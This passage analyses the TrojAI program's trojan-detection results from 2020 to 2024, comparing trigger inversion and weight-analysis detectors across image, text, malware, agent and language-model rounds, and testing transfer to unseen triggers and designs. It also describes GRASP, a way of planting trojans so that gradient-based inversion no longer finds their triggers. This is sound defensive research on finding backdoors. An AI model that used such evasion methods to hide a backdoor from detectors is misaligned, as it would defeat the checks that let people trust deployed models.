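Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" of the program. They list results for 17 rounds, more than half of the total. Purdue's detectors had an AUC of at least 0.90 in all 12 rounds listed for them. Inversion also suits the buyer's position better than weight analysis. K-Arm needs only a few clean images of each class, with no collection of trojaned models for training.

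The list makes trigger inversion look more successful than it was, because it includes SRI's reinforcement learning results, which came from an attribution detector that reconstructs no trigger, and BAIT, which reconstructs the reply instead. Inversion also worked better for some teams than for others. The Indiana University group's AUCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.95 on rounds where Purdue scored 0.90 or more. On image-classification-sep2022, SRI's inversion detector scored 0.86, while Huster and colleagues scored 0.99 using weights alone.

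Every search also takes time. K-Arm takes several minutes per model, which is acceptable for a buyer with one model to check, but a site that hosts many thousands would need a great deal of computing power. BAIT takes longer on models with larger vocabularies. An early version that always looked ahead took over 4,000 seconds on a Gemma model whose vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, so the final version looks ahead only when the next token is uncertain.

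The more serious weakness is that each search needs some idea of what the trigger looks like. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that inversion assumes a small, consistent trigger and can perform poorly when several triggers share a target or when the trigger resembles normal data. The teams repeatedly extended their methods to new kinds of trigger, but generally after the program had announced them.

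An attacker can also make the search fail. The Indiana University group found that most trojans also respond to inputs close to the trigger, which lets gradients guide a nearby search to it. The group then developed GRASP, a way of planting trojans without this response to nearby inputs. The trojans still worked, but gradient-based inversion no longer found their triggers.

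## Leaderboard results from 2020 to 2024

The best detectors had an AUC between 0.91 and 0.95 in every round from August 2020 to January 2022. In eight of the ten later rounds with a reported score, the best AUC was 0.96 or more. Detectors improved over those years, but the testers also changed the task, the triggers, the size of the models and the number of training examples, often all at once, and some later rounds suited the methods that won them.

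### The best score in each round

The table covers all 25 detection rounds. The dates come from the datasets' names and can be later than the round's actual start. For instance, the round dated February 2021 opened on 17 December 2020. The Purdue and Indiana groups both belonged to the Peraton team. A dash means the final report's tables of detector results give no score.

| Date | Task | Public training models | Best AUC | Cross-entropy | Team and method |
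|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun 2020 | Image classification | 1,000 | 0.97 (holdout set) | 0.22 | IceTorch, method unknown |
| Aug 2020 | Image classification | 1,104 | 0.91 | 0.34 | Purdue, trigger inversion |
| Dec 2020 | Image classification | 1,008 | 0.92 | 0.32 | Purdue, trigger inversion |
| Feb 2021 | Image classification | 1,007 | 0.93 | 0.34 | SRI, trigger inversion |
| Mar 2021 | Sentiment of text | 1,656 | 0.95 | 0.31 | Indiana, trigger inversion |
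| Apr 2021 | Sentiment of text | 48 | 0.94 | 0.26 | Purdue, trigger inversion |
| May 2021 | Names in text | 192 | 0.92 | 0.30 | Purdue, trigger inversion |
| Sep 2021 | Question answering | 120 | 0.92 | 0.31 | Purdue, trigger inversion |
| Jan 2022 | Three text tasks mixed | 210 | 0.92 | 0.33 | Purdue, trigger inversion |
| Aug 2022 | Object detection | 144 | 0.96 | 0.17 | Purdue, trigger inversion |
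| Sep 2022 | Image classification | 288 | 0.99 | 0.10 | Peraton, linear weight classification |
| Dec 2022 | PDF malware | 120 | 0.99 | 0.15 | ICSI, weight statistics |
| Feb 2023 | Object detection | 121 | 0.93 | 0.28 | Purdue, trigger inversion |
| Jul 2023 | LavaWorld agents | 238 | 1.00 | 0.05 | Peraton, linear weight classification |
| Aug 2023 | Question answering | 120 | 0.99 | 0.34 | Not named |
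| Aug 2023 | Randomized LavaWorld agents | 222 | 1.00 | 0.06 | SRI, attribution |
| Nov 2023 | Android malware | 120 | 0.99 | 0.11 | ICSI, weight statistics |
| Feb 2024 | Botnet traffic | 48 | 0.71 | 0.65 | SRI, method unclear |
| Mar 2024 | Botnet traffic, revised | 384 | – | – | – |
| Apr 2024 | Language models | 12 | 1.00 | 0.28 | SRI, memorisation score |
| Aug 2024 | Windows malware packers | 120 | – | – | – |
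| Sep 2024 | Colorful Memory agents | 48 | – | – | – |
| Oct 2024 | Safety Gymnasium agents | 80 | – | – | – |
| Oct 2024 | Instruction-following language models | 11 | – | – | – |
| Dec 2024 | Code in public git repositories | 60 | – | – | – |

Several entries tied on AUC. The linear method matched Purdue's 0.96 in August 2022. SRI also scored 1.00 on LavaWorld and 0.99 on the Android models, and Purdue's BAIT matched SRI's 1.00 on the language models.

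Most of these figures come from chapters in which teams described their own methods, so other teams may have scored higher. For the first round, Reese and colleagues list only Purdue's 0.91, but NIST's closing notice for that round lists holdout-set scores of 0.97 for a team called IceTorch and 0.92 for Purdue's detector. The notice does not include IceTorch's members or method. The figures for six rounds between August 2022 and August 2023 are more reliable because Huster and colleagues list the best competing entry next to their own. ICSI's two wins are less certain because its scores may not come from the hidden test set. One of its detectors also had an AUC of 0.72 on botnet traffic, in either the February or the March round.

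The early AUCs may also be slightly too low. According to NIST's guide, the main results table showed each team's submission with the lowest cross-entropy, which did not always have the highest AUC. For Purdue's second-round entry, a copy of the team's code posted on the Chinese software platform OpenI by the user jiachengyu records a cross-entropy of 0.32 and an AUC of 0.89. The final report lists 0.34 and 0.91 for the same round, which is a better AUC but a worse cross-entropy, the measure that then decided the leaderboard.

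A detector could do much better on AUC than on cross-entropy. The Indiana group's second-round detector had an AUC of 0.71, clearly better than guessing, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, about nine times the score from answering 50 percent every time. It must have given probabilities near 0 or 1 to many models that it misclassified.

### Flat scores on harder rounds

Purdue's AUC stayed between 0.90 and 0.94 for nine rounds, from June 2020 to January 2022. The program's schedule probably explains part of this, since a team that had met a round's target had more reason to prepare for the next round than to keep improving its detector for the old one. NIST declared the first round complete once teams had met the cross-entropy target of 0.347, and then released harder models. Shen and colleagues mention similar targets for the next three rounds. Purdue's reported cross-entropy was between 0.26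 and 0.34 in all nine rounds, so it always met the original target, usually by a small margin.

Running the same detector on several rounds helps separate the effect of better detectors from that of easier rounds. Shen and colleagues did this with the public models from the first four rounds, 3,231 in all, leaving out those with colour-filter triggers. The table gives each detector's AUC. TABOR and DLTND are published methods that, like Neural Cleanse, search for a trigger by optimisation.

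| Detector | Jun 2020 | Aug 2020 | Dec 2020 | Feb 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| TABOR | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| DLTND | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| K-Arm, basic version | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| K-Arm with pre-screening and symmetry check | – | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Every detector tested on both of the first two rounds did much worse on the second. DLTND was nearly as good as K-Arm in June, but by August it was not much better than guessing, and its running time had risen from 18 minutes per model to over seven hours. Shen and colleagues attribute the failures of TABOR and DLTND to false alarms from natural features that behave like triggers. Purdue's steady leaderboard score therefore reflects a real improvement, because an unchanged detector would have lost more than a tenth of a point. The difficulty of the polygon triggers seems to have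 levelled off after August 2020. K-Arm's results are less independent than the others, since Shen and colleagues developed it while these rounds were running.

NIST had the means to make the same comparison on hidden models. Kulp-McDowall told participants that when the third round opened, NIST automatically ran every container that teams were still sharing, and TrojAI announced the same for the fourth. This stopped when the program moved to text in the fifth round. TrojAI's *Round5 is Now Live* (2021) said that the software interface had changed and that the system would ignore all existing containers.

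The rounds after that have little in common. The average model file was 0.2 megabytes in the PDF round and 12.7 gigabytes in the first language-model round. The number of public training models fell from 1,656 to 12. The triggers to search for included a polygon on a road sign, a cross of lava squares and a three-word phrase. The methods with published results also changed. Trigger inversion has the best reported score in every round from August 2020 to August 2022, but published results for the linear method only begin in January 2022, and ICSI's in December 2022. In the January 2022 round, the linear method reached an average AUC of 0.77 on holdout models, even with extra training data, against Purdue's 0.92. Nobody has reported how well these two weight methods would have done in the earlier rounds.

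### Three fairer comparisons

The two sentiment rounds of spring 2021 offer a rough test of how the amount of training data affects detection. The task stayed the same, but the number of public models fell from 1,656 to 48. Purdue's AUC was 0.94 in both rounds, while the Indiana group's fell from 0.95 to 0.79. Purdue's detector searched each model for trigger words and did not need many example models, so the drop in training data would have affected it less. The comparison is imperfect because TrojAI also announced slightly different source texts and a wider range of network designs for the second round.

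Image classification returned in September 2022, with a best AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.91 to 0.93 in the three rounds from August 2020 to February 2021. The teams had only 288 public models, instead of about 1,000. Some of the gain may have come from how the models were made, because the testers had fine-tuned them from public ones, which suits the linear weight method that won.

Trigger inversion did not improve in this round. SRI's inversion detectors had scored 0.88, 0.91 and 0.93 in the three earlier rounds, but SRI scored 0.86 in September 2022. One reason may be the larger number of classes. Some of the new models distinguished as many as 120 kinds of sign, which gives 14,280 possible source-target class pairs, compared with 600 for the 25-class models of 2020. The jump to 0.99 therefore reflects a method that suited fine-tuned models and does not show that trojans in image classifiers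 had become easier to find in general.

Question answering gives the best evidence of progress. The teams had 120 public models in both September 2021 and August 2023, and the best AUC rose from 0.92 to 0.99. By a standard approximation, the margin of error is about 0.03 for the first score and 0.01 for the second, so the choice of test models is unlikely to explain the difference. The average model size also grew, from 325 megabytes to 572. The result did not depend on a single lucky entry, since the linear method scored 0.97 and ICSI's weight statistics scored 0.95.

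The detectors improved mainly at ranking models by how likely they were to contain a backdoor. The best reported cross-entropy on the leaderboard fell only modestly, from 0.31 in 2021 to 0.25 in 2023. Teams had less reason to improve their probability estimates once AUC became the main measure. The triggers may not have been equally hard to detect in the two years, so some of the seven-point rise in AUC could be due to easier triggers.

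### Object detection in February 2023

Among rounds with reported scores, the gap between methods was widest in February 2023, in the second object-detection round. The linear weight classifier and Purdue's ODSCAN had scored almost the same in the first object-detection round six months earlier, but in the second the linear classifier did no better than chance.

| Method | AUC, Aug 2022 | AUC, Feb 2023 | Cross-entropy, Feb 2023 |
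|---|---|---|---|
| Weight gradients (SRI) | – | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Linear weight classification (Peraton) | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1.14 |
| Weight statistics (ICSI) | – | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Confusion-matrix analysis (SRI) | – | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| ODSCAN (Purdue) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.28 |

Huster and colleagues tried seven versions of the linear method on this round, and all of them scored between 0.51 and 0.56. With 185 hidden models, guessing would often produce scores in that range. The main version's cross-entropy was 1.14, well above the 0.69 of a detector that always answers 50 percent, which means it was confident in some of its wrong answers.

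The first object-detection round used two network designs and one source of images, which Reese and colleagues report favoured detectors trained on labelled models. The second round used three designs and several image sources. Its 121 public models included about 40 of each design, fewer than the around 50 that the linear method usually needed, and those 40 also had to cover triggers that deleted, moved or relabelled bounding boxes. The hidden models also differed from the public ones, so patterns learned from the public set did not apply well to them.

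SRI's weight-gradient detector measures how each weight would have to change to reduce the model's error on images carrying a suspected trigger, then summarises those changes in histograms. Using these histograms instead of plain weights raised SRI's AUC from 0.68 to 0.90 on the September 2022 images and from 0.67 to 0.91 on the PDF models. But the detector failed to find the trojans in the February 2023 round. SRI's researchers suggest that their suspected triggers may have failed to activate the trojans, or that the round's triggers were too varied to leave a consistent trace in the weights.

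The same team did better with a detector based on the model's behaviour. For each suspected trigger, this confusion-matrix detector counts how often the model labels objects of one class as another, and a trained network estimates whether the pattern of mistakes indicates a trojan. The network's output does not depend on the order or names of the classes, which helps when models were trained on different image collections. The detector's AUC of 0.76 probably put it in second place, since Reese and colleagues report that ODSCAN's 0.926 was 21.4 percent above the runner-up's score, which works out at about 0.76.

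ODSCAN won by searching each model separately for a polygon that changes the labels of nearby objects, but it can do badly on other kinds of attack. Three years later, *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) tested it on three "scene-level" attacks, with two image collections and two network designs, and its accuracy was 50 percent every time. A detector that gives every model the same answer gets that score if half the models are trojaned. The paper's own detector, DistScan, averaged 96.3 percent in two of the settings. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, but slightly unfavourable settings would not easily explain a constant 50 percent.

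### Tiny agents and large language models

The near-perfect scores on game-playing agents and malware models come from reasonably large tests. The two LavaWorld rounds had 238 and 296 hidden models, and the PDF and Android rounds had 120 each. If half of 120 models are trojaned, an AUC of 0.99 has a margin of error of about 0.02. Several methods also did well on the same models. On the PDF round, ICSI's weight statistics and Boston University's detector, which measures how strongly each input feature affects the answer, both reached 0.99.

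Scores were much lower on the botnet round, where SRI reached 0.71. That round had 48 hidden models, so the margin of error is about 0.15. Even the top of that range, about 0.86, is below the results on PDF and Android malware.

The best score in the first language-model round was perfect, but the round had only 12 hidden models. If half were trojaned, a detector that guessed would have a 1 in 924 chance of ranking them perfectly, so BAIT and SRI's detector were almost certainly not guessing. But a detector with a true AUC of 0.90 would also get a perfect score about one time in five, assuming its scores for clean and trojaned models follow bell curves of equal width.

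BAIT's second perfect score, on the revised version of the round, makes luck a less likely explanation. If the revised hidden models were all new, a detector with a true AUC of 0.90 would get both perfect scores about one time in twenty. Reese and colleagues add that BAIT was the first submission on the revised models and that the next came weeks later, so BAIT could not have been tuned to its scores on those models.

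The language-model detectors ranked all the models correctly, but their probabilities showed little confidence about any of them. Their cross-entropies were therefore much less impressive, at 0.28 for SRI and 0.32 for BAIT, which is roughly what a detector would score by giving the correct answer a probability of 75 percent each time. IceTorch's cross-entropy in 2020 was lower, and therefore better, at 0.22, even though it sometimes ranked a clean model above a trojaned one.

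These results fit poorly with the final report's executive summary, where Reese and colleagues write that language models "make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible". Their reasons are that there are so many possible inputs and that attackers can use abstract concepts or the course of a conversation as triggers.

The claim holds for the older search methods. The five trigger-inversion methods that BAIT's developers adapted to language models had an average AUC of 0.61. When success required an exact match between the reply found and the reply produced, the success rate was zero on almost every model, so the researchers had to count partial matches. The claim is too strong for trojans with a fixed reply, which BAIT and SRI's detector found within the round's limits by exploiting the way language models memorise text. Whether the claim holds for weight analysis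 is an open question, because neither ICSI nor Huster and colleagues report a score on a language-model round.

The October 2024 round would have been a much better test. It had 136 hidden models, which would cut the margin of error for an AUC of 0.90 from about 0.19 to 0.05, and its trojaned models wrote advertisements instead of fixed replies. Reese and colleagues credit BAIT with winning "the two LLM rounds", but the scores they give with this claim are for the April round and its revision. Without an October score, the published results don't show whether detectors had kept up with the harder trojans. Reese and colleagues worry most about attacks that use a concept as a trigger. Neither round included any, so "obsolete" is an untested prediction for those attacks.

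### Who took part

The leaderboard was open to anyone, but Reese and colleagues concede that they engaged fewer outside researchers than they had hoped. It is hard to tell from the team names how many outsiders took part. Sixteen teams entered the third round, but a single contractor could appear under several names. For example, "Perspecta", "Perspecta-PurdueRutgers" and "Perspecta-IUB" (for Indiana University Bloomington) were all one team, which Peraton led after buying Perspecta in 2021. NIST's list of detectors that met the first-round target includes only four team names and gives no affiliations.

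When announcing both the April and May 2021 rounds, the organisers urged anyone who had not submitted "in awhile" to consider doing so (TrojAI, *Round7 is Live on the Leaderboard*, 2021). At the end of 2024, a results table for the round on removing trojans from language models had seven entries. At least three came from SRI's team and one from Peraton's, and another was NIST's own example program.

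The work of preparing a submission may have discouraged outside groups, who received only a place on the leaderboard, while contracted teams were paid. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that research code is usually written to run under its author's supervision, whereas a submission had to run unattended on NIST's machines. If a container failed to start, the team had to rebuild it, upload it, wait up to ten minutes for the system to detect it, and wait again for the error log.

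Outsiders could use the program's work more easily by downloading the models. NIST released the first round's hidden test and holdout sets soon after the round closed, and later did the same for other rounds. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), for example, uses TrojAI models as one of its harder benchmarks and measures both accuracy and scanning time. Such results are not directly comparable with the leaderboard, because researchers can see which of the once-hidden models contain trojans while developing their detector.

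## Transfer tests on unseen triggers, architectures and tasks

The leaderboard tested detectors on new models that NIST had mostly made in the same way as the public ones. A buyer could also encounter a new kind of trigger, a network architecture that the detector's developers never studied, or a task that TrojAI did not cover. There is fairly good evidence that detectors worked on new models made by the same process, but the evidence is mixed for new triggers and limited for new architectures and tasks.

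### New models from the same process

A detector that has memorised the public training models does much better on them than on the hidden test and holdout sets. A detector tuned through repeated submissions does better on the test set than on the holdout set.

Reese and colleagues looked for both patterns in the image-classification round of February 2021. They ran submissions on the training, test and holdout models and plotted the average cross-entropy on each set over time. The plots cover one leaderboard entry from Purdue and two from SRI's team.

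Purdue's first submission did poorly. The next three did very well on the training models but badly on both hidden sets, so they had probably memorised the training models. The fifth did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and met the round's target. One of SRI's entries began little better than guessing and improved gradually. Like Purdue's fifth submission, its last did better on the hidden models and worse on the training models. SRI's other entry, made with Stony Brook University, never came close to the target.

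None of the three did significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set. Reese and colleagues conclude that the teams had somewhat overfitted the training models but had not learned the test set through their submissions.

The first round's scores also show no sign of tuning to the test set. Reese and colleagues reported a lowest cross-entropy of 0.303 on that set. On the holdout set, NIST measured 0.22 and 0.23 for IceTorch's two runs and 0.28 for Purdue's, all better than the best test score. The two mislabelled test models probably explain part of the difference, since they could add about 0.09 to a good detector's cross-entropy.

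These checks cover early image rounds with about 1,000 public models each. There is more reason to suspect tuning in some later submissions. In September 2022, one team's AUC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966 after its 30th submission, while its cross-entropy fell from 0.35 to 0.26 by the 44th. Reese and colleagues attribute the drop in cross-entropy to adjustments to the detector's output probabilities.

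An entry in the PDF malware round went further and gave only two answers, 0 and 0.92. It had the round's lowest cross-entropy, 0.147, and an AUC of 0.958. If 60 of the 120 hidden models contained trojans, both figures fit a detector that answered 0.92 for all 60 of them and for 5 clean models:

- cross-entropy = [60 × (−ln 0.92) + 5 × (−ln 0.08)] / 120 = 0.147
- AUC = (55 + ½ × 5) / 60 = 0.958

For a detector with those results, the upper answer that minimises cross-entropy is 60/65, or 0.92, so the team had picked the ideal value for this test set. Answering exactly 0 was risky, because a single missed trojan would in principle make the cross-entropy infinite. The team may have derived both values from the public models or adjusted them using its leaderboard scores. Reese and colleagues do not give a holdout score, which would help to settle this. Another submission from the same team, which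 was not restricted to two values, had a worse cross-entropy of 0.244 but ranked the models better, with an AUC of 0.992.

### Old detectors on later image rounds

The testers also ran detectors from each of the August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 image rounds on models from the other rounds. The December models differed from August's only in adversarial training, according to Kulp-McDowall's announcement. In February, according to TrojAI, models could contain several triggers at once, and a trigger could be conditional. Reese and colleagues published the results as colour-coded charts of cross-entropy, which the table describes in words.

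| Detectors built for | Team | August 2020 models | December 2020 models | February 2021 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Purdue | Good | Slight success | Poor |
| August 2020 | SRI | Good | Slight success | Slight success |
| December 2020 | ARM | Poor | Good | Poor |
| December 2020 | SRI | Slightly better than ARM | Slightly worse than ARM | Slightly better than ARM |
| December 2020 | Purdue | Good for several submissions | Good | No submission did well |
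| February 2021 | SRI | Weak | Weak | Good |
| February 2021 | Purdue | Good for some submissions | Fair | Good |

Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the program, because Purdue's detectors worked on more of the rounds over time. But Purdue already had the public August and December models when it built its February detectors, so its good results on those rounds show that the team had kept its detector working on familiar material. Only tests on later rounds involved anything new, and the results on those were weak. No team's August or December detectors did well on the February models.

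Purdue's leaderboard scores met the target in each of these rounds, but the cross-round tests show that the team had to revise its detector each time to handle new triggers.

Cross-entropy may exaggerate the failures. A detector could rank the February models fairly well and still score badly if its probabilities were calibrated to the August models. Purdue's K-Arm is a possible example. One version had an AUC between 0.89 and 0.91 on the public models of all three rounds, excluding models with colour filters. But its developers had been working on those rounds, so this was not a test on unseen triggers either.

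Adversarial training seems to have made detection harder even when the triggers stayed the same, since August's detectors had only slight success on December's models. The Johns Hopkins testers found another hint of this with Tetrad, a program that searches data for likely causes. They used it to analyze the detectors' scores and the properties of the trojaned models from February 2021 and the April 2021 text round, and in both rounds they found a possible link between adversarial training and the best detector's scores.

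The effect in the February round was small and hard to explain. Models trained with the middle of three settings for the number of adversarial training steps were slightly easier to detect than models trained with the lowest or highest. The testers had not expected adversarial training to affect trojan detection, because they had used it only to help the models learn properly.

Models with two triggers were easier to detect than models with one, so the extra triggers are unlikely to explain why the older detectors failed. The new conditions on position and colour are a more plausible cause. This evidence is only suggestive, because the best detector in the analysis came from a team that had prepared for that round.

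### A checkerboard and a watermark

Huster and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on a new trigger, using 400 small networks trained to recognise pictures of clothing. Some were fully connected networks with three layers, and the others were convolutional networks with five. Each trojaned network responded every time to its trigger, which was either a checkerboard or a watermark. The checkerboard changes the picture by a small total amount, and the watermark changes no single pixel by much.

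The researchers divided the networks into two groups. Each group contained half of the clean networks and all the trojaned networks with one of the triggers. They trained the linear weight classifier on one group, tested it on the other, and then swapped the groups.

| Network | Trigger in training | Trigger in testing | AUC, unsorted weights | AUC, sorted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
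| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

With sorted weights, the classifier learned something that the two kinds of trojan had in common. The 0.83 is evidence that the direction of the test can matter, since for the same fully connected design, the classifier did much better when trained on checkerboards and tested on watermarks than the reverse. The poor unsorted scores are weak evidence about the effect of changing triggers, because the unsorted version also did very badly on these networks when the trigger stayed the same.

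The result is weak evidence about the program's harder triggers. Both triggers in the experiment add a fixed pattern to the pixels of a tiny greyscale image, so the networks may have learned them in similar ways. A colour filter has no fixed pattern, a phrase depends on the order of words, and a trigger that deletes a box from an object detector's output has no target class. Each could affect the weights differently. The networks were also far smaller than most of those in the program, and Huster and colleagues suspect that trojans are harder to find in models with a lot of spare capacity.

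The experiment changed only the trigger and kept the same pictures, network designs and people training the networks, so a side effect of the training process could also have carried over from one group to the other.

### Hidden models that differed from the public ones

Huster and colleagues tested the linear method on seven TrojAI rounds. They report a deliberate mismatch in one of them, object-detection-feb2023, whose training and test sets they describe as having "different distributions and triggers". The method did no better than chance on that round.

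NIST's *object-detection-feb2023* describes the three sets of models together and does not mention the mismatch. It says the round aimed to see how detectors adapt to different kinds of image, such as synthetic street scenes and aerial photographs, and whether spare capacity makes trojans easier to plant and harder to find. Majurski (2023) told the teams in *object-detection-feb2023 is Live on the leaderboard* that these models had more spare capacity than models trained on COCO, the photograph collection used in the August 2022 round.

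The round therefore changed the images, the triggers and the models' spare capacity at the same time, and left Huster and colleagues with about 40 public models per network design. A single AUC for the whole test set cannot separate the effects of these factors.

Before training each final linear classifier, Huster and colleagues chose how strongly to regularize its coefficients. In each of 30 trials per candidate setting, they held out a tenth of the public models. They kept the setting with the lowest cross-entropy on the held-out models. If the held-out models had been unpredictable, this procedure should have chosen strong regularization, which pulls every probability towards 50 percent. The cross-entropy on the hidden models would then have been near 0.69.

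Instead it was 1.14, so the classifier was confident and often wrong. It had probably worked on the held-out public models and then failed on the hidden ones. A difference between the two sets would explain this better than a lack of training models alone. But the researchers may have selected the 1,000 weights using all the public models, including those held out in the trials, which would have made the classifier look better than it was.

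Purdue's ODSCAN, which searches each model separately, still scored 0.93 on the same hidden models, but it assumes that triggers are polygons, and in that round they were.

### Outside tests with new shapes and filters

Two studies from outside the program had more success with new triggers on small image models, both using their own detectors. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) trained a detector on models with a broad mix of trojans and tested it on trigger shapes outside that mix. The researchers trained 256 trojaned models for each new attack.

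| New trigger shape | AUC, handwritten digits (MNIST) | AUC, small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Corners | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Diagonal | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Heart | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Watermark | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The detector did worse on photographs than on digits for every shape, but its lowest AUC was still 0.89, close to the best leaderboard scores for image classification in 2020. However, all five triggers are fixed patterns placed on an image.

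*Odyssey* (2020) tested a larger change by applying its detector to colour filters, a type of trigger new to it. For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 12 trojaned models with filter triggers for each mapping between classes. Accuracy dropped by only 2 percent. The detector looks for the direction in which small changes to an image most readily alter the model's output, so it does not need to reconstruct a patch.

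The same detector had its worst result on TrojAI's own models from December 2020, the round that introduced adversarial training. The researchers had only enough clean images to use five per class, which was too few to find the right direction. They also believe that adversarial training changes the shape of the boundary between classes, which their method relies on. The detector could handle a new trigger on models its developers had trained, but struggled on models NIST had trained differently. The second result matters more to a buyer, who has no control over how a model was trained.

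### Botnet traffic without the addresses

The two network-traffic rounds of early 2024 come close to a controlled comparison. In March, the testers randomised the machines' addresses, which the February models could have used to recognise botnet traffic. Reese and colleagues report that the task, traffic collection, network designs and poisoning method stayed the same. NIST lists the March networks as ResNet-18s and ResNet-34s.

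The change could affect trojan detection indirectly. A trojaned model treats the trigger as a sign of harmless traffic, but learning the trigger helps it less if it can already recognise such traffic by its addresses. With random addresses, the model may rely more on the trigger, which may leave a stronger mark in the weights. But the model also has to learn more about the packets' contents for its normal task, and this could hide the mark.

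The published scores do not show which effect was stronger. SRI scored 0.71 in the February round and ICSI scored 0.72 in one of the two rounds, but there is no matching score from the other round. Even a matched pair would be hard to interpret, because the number of public models rose from 48 to 384 between the rounds. A detector that learns from examples could improve just from having more of them.

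### Unfamiliar network designs

Some detectors cannot examine a model with an unfamiliar architecture. Huster and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each architecture, and they counted two models as having the same architecture only if the layers matched in type, arrangement and size. They allowed a few exceptions, such as a final layer that differs because the models have different numbers of classes. To check a model with a new architecture, a buyer would need clean and trojaned models of that architecture to train a new classifier.

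SRI hoped to avoid this limit by using detector networks that take a model's weights as input and ignore the order of its layers. A trojan in part of a network often affects the whole, so a detector might recognise the affected part in an unfamiliar design. It is unknown whether this worked, because the reported scores come from ordinary leaderboard rounds rather than tests in which SRI trained on some designs and tested on others.

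Reese and colleagues, the testers, analyzed several rounds but reported only general findings. Detector performance often did not depend on which well-known architecture a model used, but teams "did not perform well on newer architectures". The testers suggest that a weight-analysis technique that works on a ResNet may need substantial changes for a VGG network.

Compression can make even a familiar design look unfamiliar to a detector. Developers often prune a network by removing weights, or quantise it by storing the weights less precisely. Both change the distribution of the weights, which Reese and colleagues warn can look like a trojan or hide one. This is a problem for buyers because many downloadable models are compressed versions of larger ones.

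Trigger inversion depends less on the exact arrangement of the weights because it uses the network's responses to altered inputs. ODSCAN scored 0.93 in February 2023 in a round with three quite different designs, including a transformer. But the teams had public examples of all three, so the round did not test detection on an unseen design.

### From one task to another

Reese and colleagues conclude that a technique that works on images often fails on text. The general approach may stay the same, but the teams needed "significant work" to adapt it to each new field. This conclusion is based on the teams' experience, not on an experiment. Each detector expected a particular kind of model and input, so the testers could not run a detector for image classifiers on a text model and limited their cross-round tests to image classification.

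Purdue's K-Arm, ODSCAN and PICCOLO detectors all search for an input that sets off the trojan, but the group had to design a different search for whole images, for boxes within an image and for words. For language models, it built BAIT, which instead reconstructs the reply that the attacker planted. The group's experience with finding triggers in images evidently helped with other tasks, but a buyer with a new kind of model would have had to wait for new software.

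Weight analysis needed less rebuilding. Huster and colleagues used one procedure for image classifiers, object detectors, question-answering models and game-playing agents. For any given version, they tuned only the restraint on the coefficients, which the procedure chose automatically. The main version had an AUC of at least 0.89 in five of the six rounds for which they list leaderboard scores. This is the program's best evidence that a single method can work on different tasks.

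However, the trained classifiers were not carried over from one task to another. Each was trained on labelled models for its own task, so a buyer with a new task would have the method but not the labelled models needed to train a classifier.

SRI's less demanding weight detector also used histograms of weights and eigenvalues as input in every round. Its leaderboard AUC ranged from 0.98 on LavaWorld agents to 0.67 on PDF models, with 0.77 on the mixed text round. SRI could apply it to any round, but no one could have predicted its much lower score on PDF malware from its LavaWorld score.

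Reese and colleagues list as future work a test of transfer that would retrain the best detectors from one round on models from very different rounds, with no other changes. In 2022, NIST began requiring detectors to include a retraining mode, which would make this test possible.

### How much the settings matter

Retraining a detector also means choosing its settings. NIST tested how much this choice matters for two of the best detectors, one from ICSI and one from the Peraton team. Both used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it.

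Reese and colleagues are probably wrong that the 119 models in this test came from the August 2022 object-detection round. The detectors' scores and submission dates fit the PDF malware round, and the attack methods listed for the models are ones the testers used in cybersecurity rounds.

The testers changed one setting at a time and kept the others at the team's recommended values. For each setting, they tried 128 values within the team's suggested range, retrained the detector each time, and ran it on all 119 models. This gave 15,232 verdicts per setting. They counted a verdict as wrong if the detector scored a clean model above 0.5 or a trojaned model below 0.5.

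| Detector | Setting varied | Wrong verdicts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICSI | Features available when building trees | 3,135 | 20.6% |
| ICSI | Learning rate | 1,559 | 10.2% |
| ICSI | Number of trees | 920 | 6.0% |
| ICSI | Depth of trees | 818 | 5.4% |
| ICSI | Examples needed to split a branch | 212 | 1.4% |
| ICSI | Examples needed at the end of a branch | 158 | 1.0% |
| Peraton | Learning rate | 1,382 | 9.1% |
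| Peraton | Depth of trees | 1,139 | 7.5% |
| Peraton | Number of trees | 1,077 | 7.1% |
| Peraton | Noise in the input measurements | 1,024 | 6.7% |
| Peraton | Number of input measurements | 1,024 | 6.7% |

ICSI's detector had an AUC of 0.987 on the leaderboard, but when the testers varied the number of features, it was wrong about a fifth of the time. Most of these errors were false alarms, with 27 percent of clean models and 14 percent of trojaned ones misclassified. The learning rate, which controls how strongly each new tree changes the result, also affected performance considerably.

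Peraton's detector was steadier than its error rates suggest. For each of two settings, it made 1,024 errors, 640 on clean models and 384 on trojaned ones. It would produce these counts if it misclassified the same five clean and three trojaned models at all 128 values of the setting. If so, neither setting affected any classification. Even the learning rate raised the error rate by only 2.4 percentage points.

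The testers also checked whether the wrong verdicts came from a distinct part of each range, which a user could avoid. This was true of the last two ICSI settings in the table. For most of the others, the values that gave wrong verdicts overlapped heavily with those that gave right ones, so no range was obviously safe.

Reese and colleagues do not report how the AUC changed. It may have changed less than the verdicts, because a detector can score many clean models just over 0.5 and still rank the trojaned ones higher. They also do not state whether the 119 models were the ones used for retraining. If they were, the error rates on new models would probably be higher.

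Before this test, the testers had tried two standard methods, Sobol and FAST, that divide the variation in a detector's answers among its settings. For an answer Y and a setting X, the basic measure is

sensitivity = variance of the average Y at each value of X / total variance of Y

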